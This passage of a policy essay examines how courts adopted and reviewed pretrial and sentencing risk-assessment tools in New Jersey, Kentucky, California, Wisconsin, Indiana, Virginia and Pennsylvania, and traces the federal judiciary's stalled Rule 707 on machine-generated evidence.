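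For some defendants, this reversed what Travis's appeal had achieved. The revised framework applies the new law to first-degree robbery when the defendant also faces a firearms charge, as Travis did. Someone arrested today on the same charges, with the same lowest scores, would again receive a recommendation that could count as sufficient evidence for detention. But this time elected legislators have chosen the result, so if a defendant challenges it, the justices will be reviewing the legislature's policy rather than their own.

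The judiciary has continued to promote the system. In 2023 Rabner reconvened the committee to study problems that had followed the pandemic, and it made 31 more recommendations. That April the New Jersey Judiciary published *Criminal Justice Reform in New Jersey* (2023), a brochure under his name and Grant's that calls the assessment "proven" and says it uses "bias-free factors". But age is one of the nine facts, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that age is correlated with race in American criminal data because Black defendants tend to be younger. A defendant might ask the Supreme Court to decide whether the tool is biased. A chief justice who has chaired a committee can plausibly say that he has an open mind about its results, but that is harder after a brochure in his name has called the tool's factors free of bias.

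### What happened to defendants

The reform reduced the number of people in jail because they were poor. In the 2012 count of the jail population, 1,547 people, or 12 percent, were held on bail of $2,500 or less. In the counts from 2020 to 2024, that share never exceeded 1.2 percent, according to the New Jersey Judiciary. Judges set money bail only 44 times in 2017.

The pretrial jail population fell from 8,899 at the end of 2015 to 4,995 at the end of 2018, a drop of 43.9 percent. Nearly half of that drop came before the law took effect in January 2017, in a period when the judiciary asked judges to review the cases of people who had not made bail. Statewide use of the tool did not cause that early decline. The judiciary's request contributed to it, and the judiciary could have made the same request without buying or adopting any software.

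The best outside evidence comes from the research organisation MDRC. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, used records of nearly 1.8 million arrests between 2009 and 2017. They projected the trend before the reform into 2017 and compared the projection with what happened. For July 2017 they estimated that:

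- police made 12.5 percent fewer arrests than expected, almost entirely because of fewer arrests for minor offences;
- about as many people as expected entered jail;
- 36.2 percent fewer stayed for ten days or more, 1,150 people instead of a projected 1,804.

This design can show that something changed when the reform began, but it cannot isolate the tool's effect, because the state also nearly abolished money bail, introduced supervision and set trial deadlines on the same day. Newark was changing its police tactics at about the same time, although excluding its county made little difference to the arrest figures. The study is independent in that outside researchers did the analysis, but the courts supplied the data and the funding came from Arnold Ventures, the successor to the foundation that developed the tool. Anderson and colleagues left missed court dates and new arrests to later reports.

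The main figures for those outcomes come from the judiciary, which followed people from release until their case ended or the end of October in the following year, whichever came first.

| Year of arrest | Charged with a new serious (indictable) offence | Court appearance rate | Cases finished by the cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 (money bail) | 12.7% | 92.7% | 80.4% |
| 2017 | 13.7% | 89.4% | 78.2% |
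| 2020 | 20.3% | over 97% | 47.7% |
| 2023 | 17.6% | over 90% | 46.9% |

Rabner reported the changes in new charges and court appearances with a warning from the judiciary's experts that such small changes probably mean little. That is reasonable for new charges, which rose by one percentage point in a year when the state released far more people without bail. It is less convincing for missed court appearances, which rose from 7.3 to 10.6 percent, an increase of nearly half. Rabner argues that few defendants actually fled, citing the fact that courts finished almost as many cases as before.

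The later rise in new charges is hard to interpret. Courts stopped holding jury trials for much of 2020, so defendants spent longer on release and had more time to be charged again. The state also began erasing more old records, which removed many low-risk people from the figures and pushed up the rate among those who remained. Some of the increase could still be real. The judiciary's report doesn't give a rate per month on release, which would help separate these explanations. The share of people charged with the most serious violent crimes or gun crimes while on release stayed between 1 and 1.5 percent from 2021 to 2023.

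The judiciary also validates the tool each year. Among people released in 2023, 10.9 percent of those with a new-crime score of 1 faced a new charge, compared with 66.2 percent of those with a score of 6. Of the people with a violence flag, 20.3 percent were charged with a new violent offence, compared with 7.7 percent of those without one. The tool therefore sorts people by risk, but about four in five of the people it flagged for violence were not charged with a new violent offence. Showing that judges decide better with the tool would take a randomised trial like the one described earlier, but a court system that uses the tool everywhere has no comparison group.

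Racial disparity in the jail population has hardly changed. Black people made up about 54 percent of that population in 2012, 60 percent in 2021 and 55.9 percent in 2024, in a state where they are 15.2 percent of residents. The gap in waiting times did narrow. Black defendants waited an average of 10.7 days in jail before their first release in 2014 and 5 days in 2017, while the average for white defendants fell from 5.3 to 2.9 days.

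### Kentucky, where judges drifted back

New Jersey's judiciary studied Kentucky before adopting a bail tool. Kentucky's court system had run its own pretrial services agency for decades, and the agency's staff were already scoring defendants' risk when a 2011 law made judges consider the score in every bail decision. The law also required judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they found a reason not to. In 2013 the state switched to the Public Safety Assessment.

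Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that the 2011 law immediately changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial. Most of the change wore off over the next few years as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose. After allowing for differences in regional trends within the state, she found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

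Her study measures the combined effect of the tool and the law, so it can't show that the scores themselves were useless. It shows that a court system can fully support a tool, supply the staff and put a score in front of every judge, yet see little lasting effect. Backing from a state's judicial leaders does not bind individual judges, who have to answer for releases that go wrong.

New Jersey's trial judges were sceptical too. One judge with about twenty years' experience complained at a 2015 training session, "I don't need anyone to tell me how to set bail". Some of the difference probably comes from the judiciary's efforts to persuade judges, which included more than 100 training and outreach sessions with the attorney general and the public defender. But the law matters at least as much. New Jersey judges may order money bail only when no other condition will ensure that a defendant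 appears in court, and they can't detain anyone unless a prosecutor asks. Kentucky judges who distrusted a score could go back to setting money bail, but New Jersey judges had almost lost that option. This suggests that the lasting change came more from the statute than from the score.

### California, where voters refused

In California, the judiciary's proposal became law but never took effect. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye appointed a workgroup, made up almost entirely of judges, to study pretrial detention. It concluded that the existing system endangered the public and worsened inequality, and in October 2017 it recommended replacing money bail with risk assessment and supervision. Legislators passed Senate Bill 10 in 2018, Governor Jerry Brown signed it that August, and the chief justice welcomed it.

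The law would have made the courts responsible for assessing people after arrest. Local court rules would have influenced who stayed in jail before seeing a judge, and the Judicial Council, which the chief justice chairs, would have written statewide rules. The ACLU's California affiliates had supported an earlier version but withdrew their support because they thought the final one gave judges too much power to detain people. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business, collected enough signatures to suspend the law and force a referendum. In November 2020, about 56 percent of voters rejected the law in the vote on Proposition 25.

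The California workgroup's report gave authority to the reform and helped to get a bill through. It also made the courts the sponsor of a system that would enlarge their own role, while the bail industry and some civil rights groups opposed it. New Jersey's committee had included the public defender and the ACLU alongside prosecutors, but California's workgroup had no such members. Voters in both states voted only after legislators had passed a detailed law. New Jersey's vote came within three months, on an amendment that legislators had put to voters, while California's came more than two years later, in a referendum that the bail industry had forced. A broader committee might have kept the support of civil liberties groups, though that might not have been enough to win the referendum.

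A case on money bail was already before the state Supreme Court. A San Francisco judge had set bail at $350,000 for Kenneth Humphrey, a retired man accused of stealing a few dollars and a bottle of cologne from a neighbour. In *In re Humphrey*, decided in March 2021, the justices held unanimously that a court may not keep someone in jail solely because he can't afford bail. Judges must consider what a defendant can pay and whether other conditions would be enough, and may detain him only on clear and convincing evidence that nothing short of detention would be. Cantil-Sakauye joined the opinion, less than four years after her own workgroup gave her a report condemning the bail system's dependence on money.

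Her position was easier than Rabner's because the workgroup had only taken a view on an issue, and the case did not challenge any of the Court's own tools, rules or forms. The ruling also achieved part of what the workgroup wanted without requiring any county to use a risk score. For a court that believes its bail system is unjust, an ordinary appeal like this may be the safer way to change it, because both sides can argue and the judges do not have to administer the result.

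## Sentencing tools and the judges who reviewed or designed them

Courts also use risk-assessment tools in sentencing, which is harder to justify than using them for bail. A bail judge mainly has to predict what a defendant will do before trial, but a sentencing judge also has to decide what punishment the crime deserves, and a risk score doesn't help with that.

Four states gave judges different roles in choosing these tools. Wisconsin's corrections department picked a company's product whose workings were secret, and the state's highest court reviewed it four years later. In Indiana, the judges' own policy body had promoted risk scores for 15 years when the state Supreme Court ruled on them. Virginia and Pennsylvania gave the work to sentencing commissions that include judges. The Wisconsin justices raised the most doubts, as expected if judges go easier on tools they helped to bring in,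 but they adopted nearly the same rule as Indiana's.

### Wisconsin: a secret formula and a written warning

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still take the shooting charges into account. The presentence report came with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales: pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores should not be used to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to lock someone up. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment,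 and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. He claimed that he could not check the score's accuracy, that it described a group and not him, and that it took his gender into account.

The claim about accuracy arose because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret, so nobody in court knew how it weighed the answers. The justices replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any mistakes. This answers only part of the objection, because a defendant who confirms that the report counted his arrests correctly still doesn't know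 how much they raised his score. A badly chosen weight would also affect everybody the tool scored. A contract term against secrecy would have avoided the problem.

The corrections department's manual supported the claim about groups. According to the manual, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision would score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The justices held that a judge who weighs the score alongside other facts still gives an individual sentence. They noted that the department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases.

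The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. The justices decided that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. He did not argue that the tool violated his right to equal protection, which might have been a better argument. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although the state had statistics to support the difference.

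No justice dissented. Judges may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every presentence report that includes a score must carry these limits and five warnings:

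- The company has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
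- The developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Loomis's own case gives reason to doubt that warnings work. His presentence report already contained the two most important limits, and the justices took this as proof that the judge knew about them. Yet the judge cited the tool when he ruled out probation, a decision about whether to lock someone up. The warnings also don't tell a judge how far to discount a score. A warning that "some studies have raised questions" could justify ignoring the score or changing nothing.

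The sentence stood because the judge later said he would have imposed the same one without the score. He may well have been right, given Loomis's record, but a judge can be sincerely mistaken about this, since people are poor at telling how much a number has influenced them. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged an identical sentence imposed without any mention of COMPAS, which left the justices little reason to send the case back. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, though an appeals court would find it hard to tell which a trial judge had done.

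The justices also had trouble understanding the tool. They wrote that they were in no position to judge the research on it, which had conflicting results. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A 2010 study for the same system found it reliable, though its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without explanation. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She acknowledged that the company wanted courts to keep using its product, but the justices cited its user guide anyway. She would have required trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

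Abrahamson also cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that holds generally, Wisconsin accepted a secret formula when a public one would have been just as accurate.

Both supporters and critics of the tool could find something to like in the ruling. Equivant, formerly Northpointe, announced it under the heading *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) focused on the justices' concerns and the warnings they wanted.

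The justices had some earlier involvement too. In 2004 their own advisory committee set up a subcommittee to find policies that would improve public safety and reduce imprisonment, and their opinion praised Wisconsin's leadership in research-based sentencing. They had promoted the general approach without choosing the product, which in the ethics committees' terms meant taking a view on an issue. This may help explain why they kept a tool they had so many doubts about, though the trial judge's statement that the score made no difference would probably have been enough reason on its own.

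### The dispute over COMPAS and race

The warning about minority offenders came partly from an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica published in May 2016, seven weeks after the lawyers argued Loomis's appeal. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was far more likely to rate Black defendants as higher risk, and that among those who did, it was more likely to rate white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing mainly that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

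Both sides could be right about the same scores. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 people in each of two groups as high or low risk, and police rearrest more people in group A than in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 400 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Share of these rearrested | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Share of these rearrested | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
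| False alarms: labelled high risk, among people not rearrested | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Missed: labelled low risk, among people rearrested | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe argued, because police rearrest 60 percent of people labeled high-risk and 20 percent of those labeled low-risk in each group. But the tool's errors differ between the groups, as ProPublica argued. Among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to have been labeled high-risk, and the tool misses a larger share of rearrests in group B.

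A court could try to fix this by removing the high-risk label from some people in group A. To lower the group's false-alarm rate to 14 percent, it would have to relabel 285 of the group's 500 high-risk people, picked at random. Police rearrest 271, or about 35 percent, of the 785 people in group A then labeled low risk. The two groups' false-alarm rates would be equal, but "low risk" would mean a 35 percent chance of rearrest in group A and 20 percent in the other group.

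The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let *a* be the rearrest rate among people labelled high risk and *b* the rate among people labelled low risk, with both the same in every group. If a group's overall rearrest rate is *p*, the share of it that the tool labels high risk must be (*p* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). The false-alarm rate is that share multiplied by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*). Both the share and the multiplier rise with *p*, so the group that police rearrest more often has a higher false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rates are equal only if the groups have the same rearrest rate, or if everyone labelled high risk is rearrested and there are no false alarms.

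COMPAS has ten levels, so its real figures are messier, but this conflict was central to the dispute. Publishing the formula would not have settled it, because people would still have to choose between the two kinds of fairness. A judge reading one defendant's score has most reason to care that it means the same thing for everybody, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about false alarms. Wisconsin's warning does not explain this conflict to sentencing judges.

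### Indiana: ruling on the judiciary's own policy

Six years before Loomis's case, the Indiana Supreme Court considered two other tools in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik, aged 20, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department gave him the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which covers a person's criminal record, work, family, friends and attitudes, and a screening test for drug and alcohol dependence. He scored high on both. The trial judge mentioned the results twice and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

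Indiana's judiciary set a policy of using risk assessment, and supplied evidence for it, before the state's Supreme Court approved it. The Judicial Conference, through which the state's judges make policy, had been directing probation departments to assess offenders' risks and needs since 1995. On 23 April 2010 the conference's board adopted recommendations for widespread use of an expanded system. The Supreme Court ruled for the state on 9 June and cited the board's action as evidence of strong support for such tools. It took much of its account of their history and benefits from a brief by the Indiana Judicial Center, an agency of the courts.

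The conflict was institutional and fairly mild. The board had endorsed a different system from the LSI-R and had not considered Malenchik's sentence. The opinion doesn't mention whether any of the five justices took part in the board's decision, which a defendant would want to know.

All five justices agreed that the scores were reliable enough for sentencing. They rejected a lower appeals court's 2008 concern that scoring models undercut a judge's duty to fit the sentence to the person, and said trial judges should consider the scores if possible. Judges could not treat the scores as aggravating or mitigating circumstances, or use them to set the overall length of a sentence. They could use them to decide whether to suspend part of the sentence, or to choose treatment and terms of probation.

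This limit also hurts defendants with good scores. In the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010), a summary of a case decided the same day, the defendant wanted a fairly low LSI-R score to count in favour of a lighter sentence, but under Malenchik's rule a low score can't be a mitigating circumstance. Yet the length of a sentence is hard to separate from the way someone serves it. Malenchik's six-year sentence meant at most four years in prison because the judge suspended two. If a judge may use a score to make that decision, the score can affect how long someone spends in prison.

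The justices were less sceptical of the evidence than Wisconsin's justices later were. They cited a series of favourable studies and one critical study, done for Pennsylvania's parole board in 2003, but did not discuss the critical one. Parts of the LSI-R depend on the assessor's opinion, such as how much crime there is in a person's neighbourhood or whether they should use their free time better. The justices acknowledged this, but thought it was enough that a trial judge could disagree with the assessor. When Malenchik objected that family trouble and poverty should carry no weight, they pointed out that legislators already required presentence reports to cover both. That requirement means a judge may know these facts, but it does not determine how many points they should add to the score.

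Indiana's court heard from more people than Wisconsin's did. It invited outside briefs, and groups representing prosecutors, public defenders and the Indianapolis bar joined the case. Wisconsin's justices were less involved in choosing their state's tool, but they refused to hear from the one company that could have explained it.

Wisconsin's court borrowed heavily from the Indiana ruling, including the rule against using scores to set the length of a sentence. The main difference was Wisconsin's five warnings. The Wisconsin justices' greater distance from the tool may partly explain the warnings, but the later date may also have played a part. By 2016 they could draw on six more years of research and on ProPublica's analysis. They were also dealing with a formula that nobody outside the company could examine.

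### Virginia: a public tool that judges often ignored

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and made offenders serve at least 85 percent of their sentences. Its new sentencing commission, which includes judges, had to identify low-risk nonviolent offenders who could be kept out of prison to free up beds for violent ones. The commission wrote sentencing guidelines, as the federal commission in *Mistretta* did, but Virginia's are voluntary.

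To build the tool, the commission studied a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders and looked for facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years. These included the type of offence, age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. After a trial in six judicial circuits and a revision, the commission launched the tool statewide in July 2002. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points on a worksheet. If the total is low enough, they tick a box on the cover page marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", meaning probation or a shorter stay in jail. The worksheet is open to the judge and to anyone who wants to study the formula.

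The best evidence on the results comes from *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), by Megan Stevenson, who also studied Kentucky's bail law, and the economist Jennifer Doleac. They made two main comparisons using the commission's sentencing records, which they got through a public records request.

One comparison was between offenders who scored just below the cut-off and those who scored just above it. These people were much alike, so any sharp difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges, and the prosecutors who negotiate most sentences, were clearly paying attention to the recommendation.

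The other comparison measured the overall effect. Stevenson and Doleac took the change in sentences after July 2002 for offenders eligible for scoring and subtracted the change over the same period for those who weren't. Anything else that altered sentencing across the state should have affected both groups. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

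| Outcome | Change after adoption | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | No detectable change | Lower |
| New felony conviction within three years | Up about 1 percentage point | Not simulated |
| Offenders under 23, compared with older ones | 4 points more likely to go to jail or prison; sentences 12% longer | 15 points more likely; sentences about half as long again |
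| Black offenders, compared with white ones | No detectable change | Possibly a small increase in the gap |

The tool did not reduce the number of people in jail and prison, because judges also treated the lack of a recommendation as information. They gave lighter sentences to low scorers and heavier ones to high scorers, and the two effects cancelled out. The small rise in reoffending may not be real, since a check in Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) put it at 0.8 of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that the tool produced no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

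Judges diverted only 44 percent of the offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion, and 16 percent of those it did not. One reason is that some judges had little faith in the tool. One told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." Another is that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the recommendation. Virginia's legislators reappoint judges every eight years, and since 2009 they have formally considered how often a judge follows the sentencing guidelines. But the recommendation only widened the range of sentences that counted as following the guidelines, so a judge who ignored it and imposed the usual sentence was still in compliance.

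Judges tended to depart from the tool's recommendations in favor of young offenders. Offenders under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older offenders with the same risk score and recommended sentence. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and many grow out of crime. The tool, however, added 13 points to the risk score of anyone under 30, more than the nine it added for five or more earlier terms behind bars. Age is a good predictor of reoffending, so an accurate tool will recommend harsher treatment for young people, whom judges consider less blameworthy.

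Judges' discretion did not help everybody. Among offenders with the same score and recommended sentence, and allowing for differences between judges, the appendix shows that sentences were about 23 percent shorter for those under 23 but about 12 percent longer for Black offenders than for white ones. The working paper found that the racial gap in sentence length widened by about 17 percent after adoption in the courts that responded most to the tool. That analysis was exploratory, and the summary of the journal version omits the finding. The scoring also favoured white offenders, who were 11 percentage points more likely to qualify as low risk than Black offenders with the same recommended sentence. Employment and marital status were among the main reasons, though neither has anything to do with blame.

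The commission removed such social factors when it revised the tool in 2013. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this changed incarceration, sentence lengths, racial gaps or reoffending. This offers some reassurance to a court that doubts whether a social factor belongs in a tool, since removing it may have little effect on these outcomes.

A better formula would probably not have helped much. Virginia's tool had an AUC of 0.579, near the bottom of the range for sentencing tools. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with far more information, and it reached only 0.591. They attributed the low scores partly to how similar the offenders were, since all had committed drug, theft or fraud offences.

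Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders departed further from its intended use. It could only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent for higher scores. Yet after the state introduced it in 2001, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 24 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges used low scores to protect themselves from criticism, a purpose the tool's designers had not planned for. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends does a judge more damage than locking up someone who wouldn't have, and a low score is a second opinion the judge can cite.

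### Pennsylvania: objections before adoption

Pennsylvania's legislators ordered the state's sentencing commission, whose members include judges, to adopt a risk-assessment tool to help determine appropriate sentences. The commission spent years publishing proposals for comment, and in April 2018 one of its policy specialists introduced the tool to a conference of local criminal justice boards. Stevenson and Doleac's August 2023 appendix lists Pennsylvania among the states that use risk assessment at sentencing, but it cites the statute and that 2018 presentation, neither of which shows how often judges use the tool.

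The main benefit of Pennsylvania's slow process was that critics could object before the tool affected anybody's sentence, as they did over the plan to count an offender's county. They only had to read the proposal and come to a hearing or write a letter. Loomis could object to COMPAS only after a judge had sentenced him, and he had to do so without seeing the formula.

Public comment works best, though, on a factor that people can recognise as unfair from its name, such as the county someone comes from. Fewer people will notice a poor cut-off score, or a scoring rule that conflicts with the way judges treat young offenders. A commission can find those problems only by testing the tool on past cases and showing the results to the judges who would use it.

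Pennsylvania's parole board, a separate body, uses a more complex tool called a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no other machine-learning tool in real use for predicting crime. A random forest is much harder to print on a worksheet, so a commission that wanted the same kind of public scrutiny would have to publish test results as well as the weights.

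### How far distance explains the differences

The Virginia results are a reason not to expect too much from judges' expertise. The commission that gave the heaviest points to youth included judges, yet judges across the state kept treating youth as a reason for leniency. The commission's judges may have raised the problem and lost the argument, or they may have thought the tool was only meant to predict crime. Either way, having a few judges on the commission did not produce a tool that their colleagues wanted to follow.

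Openness seems to depend more on who owns the tool than on whether judges helped to make it. Public bodies built the Virginia and Pennsylvania tools, so no company had a trade secret to protect. A corrections department that built its own tool could be just as open without judges, and a judge who signed a contract like Wisconsin's would have been bound by the same secrecy. Openness also made later review easier. Stevenson and Doleac could test Virginia's tool because the commission kept records of every felony sentence and released them, while the Wisconsin justices could not get a full account of COMPAS from either side.

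The court cases are limited evidence about later review. Loomis and Malenchik both had long criminal records, and both supreme courts concluded that the sentences stood without the scores. Neither court had to decide what happens when a score makes the difference between prison and probation, and a judge's attachment to a tool would matter most in such a case. An appeal by a defendant with a short record and a high score would be a much better test of whether that attachment affects review.

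The four states also differed in too many ways to show what effect judges' involvement had. They used different tools under different laws, and their courts ruled in different years, with different amounts of research and publicity. There is only one example of each arrangement. The Virginia study had a comparison group, but it measured the effect of the tool, not of the commission's membership, because every circuit received the same tool from the same commission.

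To isolate the effect of judges, researchers would need to compare several similar states that use the same tool, some with judges on the design body and some without. States are unlikely to arrange their institutions for such an experiment. A commission could learn something more easily by recording which changes its judge members proposed, running the tool on old cases with and without each change, and publishing the difference.

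## Writing evidence rules that the same judges will apply

Judges were writing general rules and then deciding cases under them long before any court used a risk score. In 1934 Congress gave the Supreme Court power to write rules of procedure for the federal trial courts, and committees of judges and lawyers now draft those rules and the rules of evidence. People who defend judges helping to choose AI tools can cite this practice, which most lawyers accept. The strength of that defense depends on the procedure judges follow when they write a rule. The federal judiciary's attempt at a rule on AI evidence is a good example of that procedure.

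### What Rule 707 would do

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party calling an expert witness has to persuade the judge that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. A party may be able to avoid these requirements by offering a program's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who "pressed the button" but doesn't know how the system works. The hearsay rule, which keeps out many statements made outside court, doesn't help much either. It exists mainly because an absent speaker can't be cross-examined, whereas a program can't be cross-examined even in court.

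Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in New York, chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts rule changes for the federal courts. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's tests to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, such as a program's finding that two works of art are substantially similar. The first draft, which Law360 printed, exempted the output of "basic scientific instruments".

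Rule 707 would not have helped Eric Loomis or anyone contesting a bail score, because the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply at sentencing or bail hearings, and most states have similar exemptions. Under the rule, a prosecutor would have to prove that a facial recognition match was reliable before showing it to a jury, but a judge could still consider a risk score at sentencing without that proof.

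### From draft to delay

A new evidence rule needs approval from four bodies within the judiciary, and Congress can then block it. The dates up to May 2026 come mostly from a chronology by the law firm Proskauer.

| Stage | Who acts | What happened to Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules | Voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish it |
| Release for comment | Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committees | Approved on 10 June 2025 |
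| Public comment | Anyone | 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026 |
| Recommendation to adopt | Advisory Committee | Declined on 7 May 2026 |
| Approval | Standing Committee, then the Judicial Conference | Not reached |
| Adoption | Supreme Court | Not reached |
| Chance to block it | Congress | Not reached |

Nobody had sent a comment by early November 2025, almost three months after publication, according to minutes published with the May agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The committee eventually received more than 70 comments and held two public hearings in January.

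Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that the term literally covers a computer printout. It complained that judges would have to identify such evidence by Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it," a line that a California ethics committee also used about the administration of justice.

The foundation also predicted that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied to critics who feared that it would help parties use AI evidence without an expert. "The status quo already allows this," she wrote, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the current law, but a rule that describes how to use such evidence without an expert could still give more lawyers the idea.

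A few commenters thought it was too early for a rule because no problem had yet appeared. LexVisio (2026), an expert-witness directory, reports that critics also feared too many side disputes over whether evidence was admissible. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right if such evidence is common in criminal cases and rare elsewhere.

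The committee's redraft covers "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 act of Congress, and requires notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. An explanatory note suggests that this proof might include convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate.

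These changes were big enough to need a new round of comment, but on 7 May the committee decided not to start one. It wanted technology experts and lawyers to examine the redraft in the autumn and help it decide whether a rule was necessary. It therefore did not ask the Standing Committee, which met on 3 and 4 June, to approve anything on AI.

The committee also held back a draft on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images that look genuine. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who calls an item a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it is probably authentic, a higher standard than usual. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed every federal trial judge, and only 15 of the 931 who answered had dealt with a deepfake challenge. More than half the judges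 did not answer, so the share is uncertain, but the committee had some reason to wait. It plans to keep a finished draft ready in case deepfakes become common.

The autumn meeting was scheduled for 15 October in Boston, open to the public in person or online. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which speaks for corporate defendants, asked the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. On 16 October IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had also warned that deepfakes could cause difficulty for courts. But the project seems to be losing support. Law360 attributes the move towards shelving it to worries about the burden on lawyers, slow rulemaking and the difficulty of defining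 AI.

Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the rule is years away. On the usual timetable, a draft released for comment in the summer of 2027 would reach the Supreme Court in late 2028 and take effect in December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) also put the earliest effective date more than three years away.

### What the procedure adds

Four of the advisory committee's nine members are not judges. Two are private lawyers, one is a federal public defender, and one represents the Justice Department, whose prosecutors would often offer AI evidence. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing Rule 707, and in May 2026 the public defender cast the only vote against publishing a change on tribal records. On a court AI committee made up of judges and court staff, no member would have a client whose interests gave them reason to object.

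The minutes also record the arguments. In May the Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that judges would be unlikely to enforce the deepfake draft's notice requirement against criminal defendants. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, replied that the draft included the requirement because the department had suggested it. A defence lawyer could quote that exchange in a dispute over the requirement years later. By contrast, Hassan Travis's lawyers could not have found a public debate over whether New Jersey's bail framework should recommend detention for every first-degree robbery charge.

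Publishing a draft rule also lets the committee back down. Furman's report explains that releasing a draft created no presumption that the rule would go forward, and what happened with Rule 707 confirms this. A court will find it much harder to change its mind once it has paid for software and trained its staff to use it.

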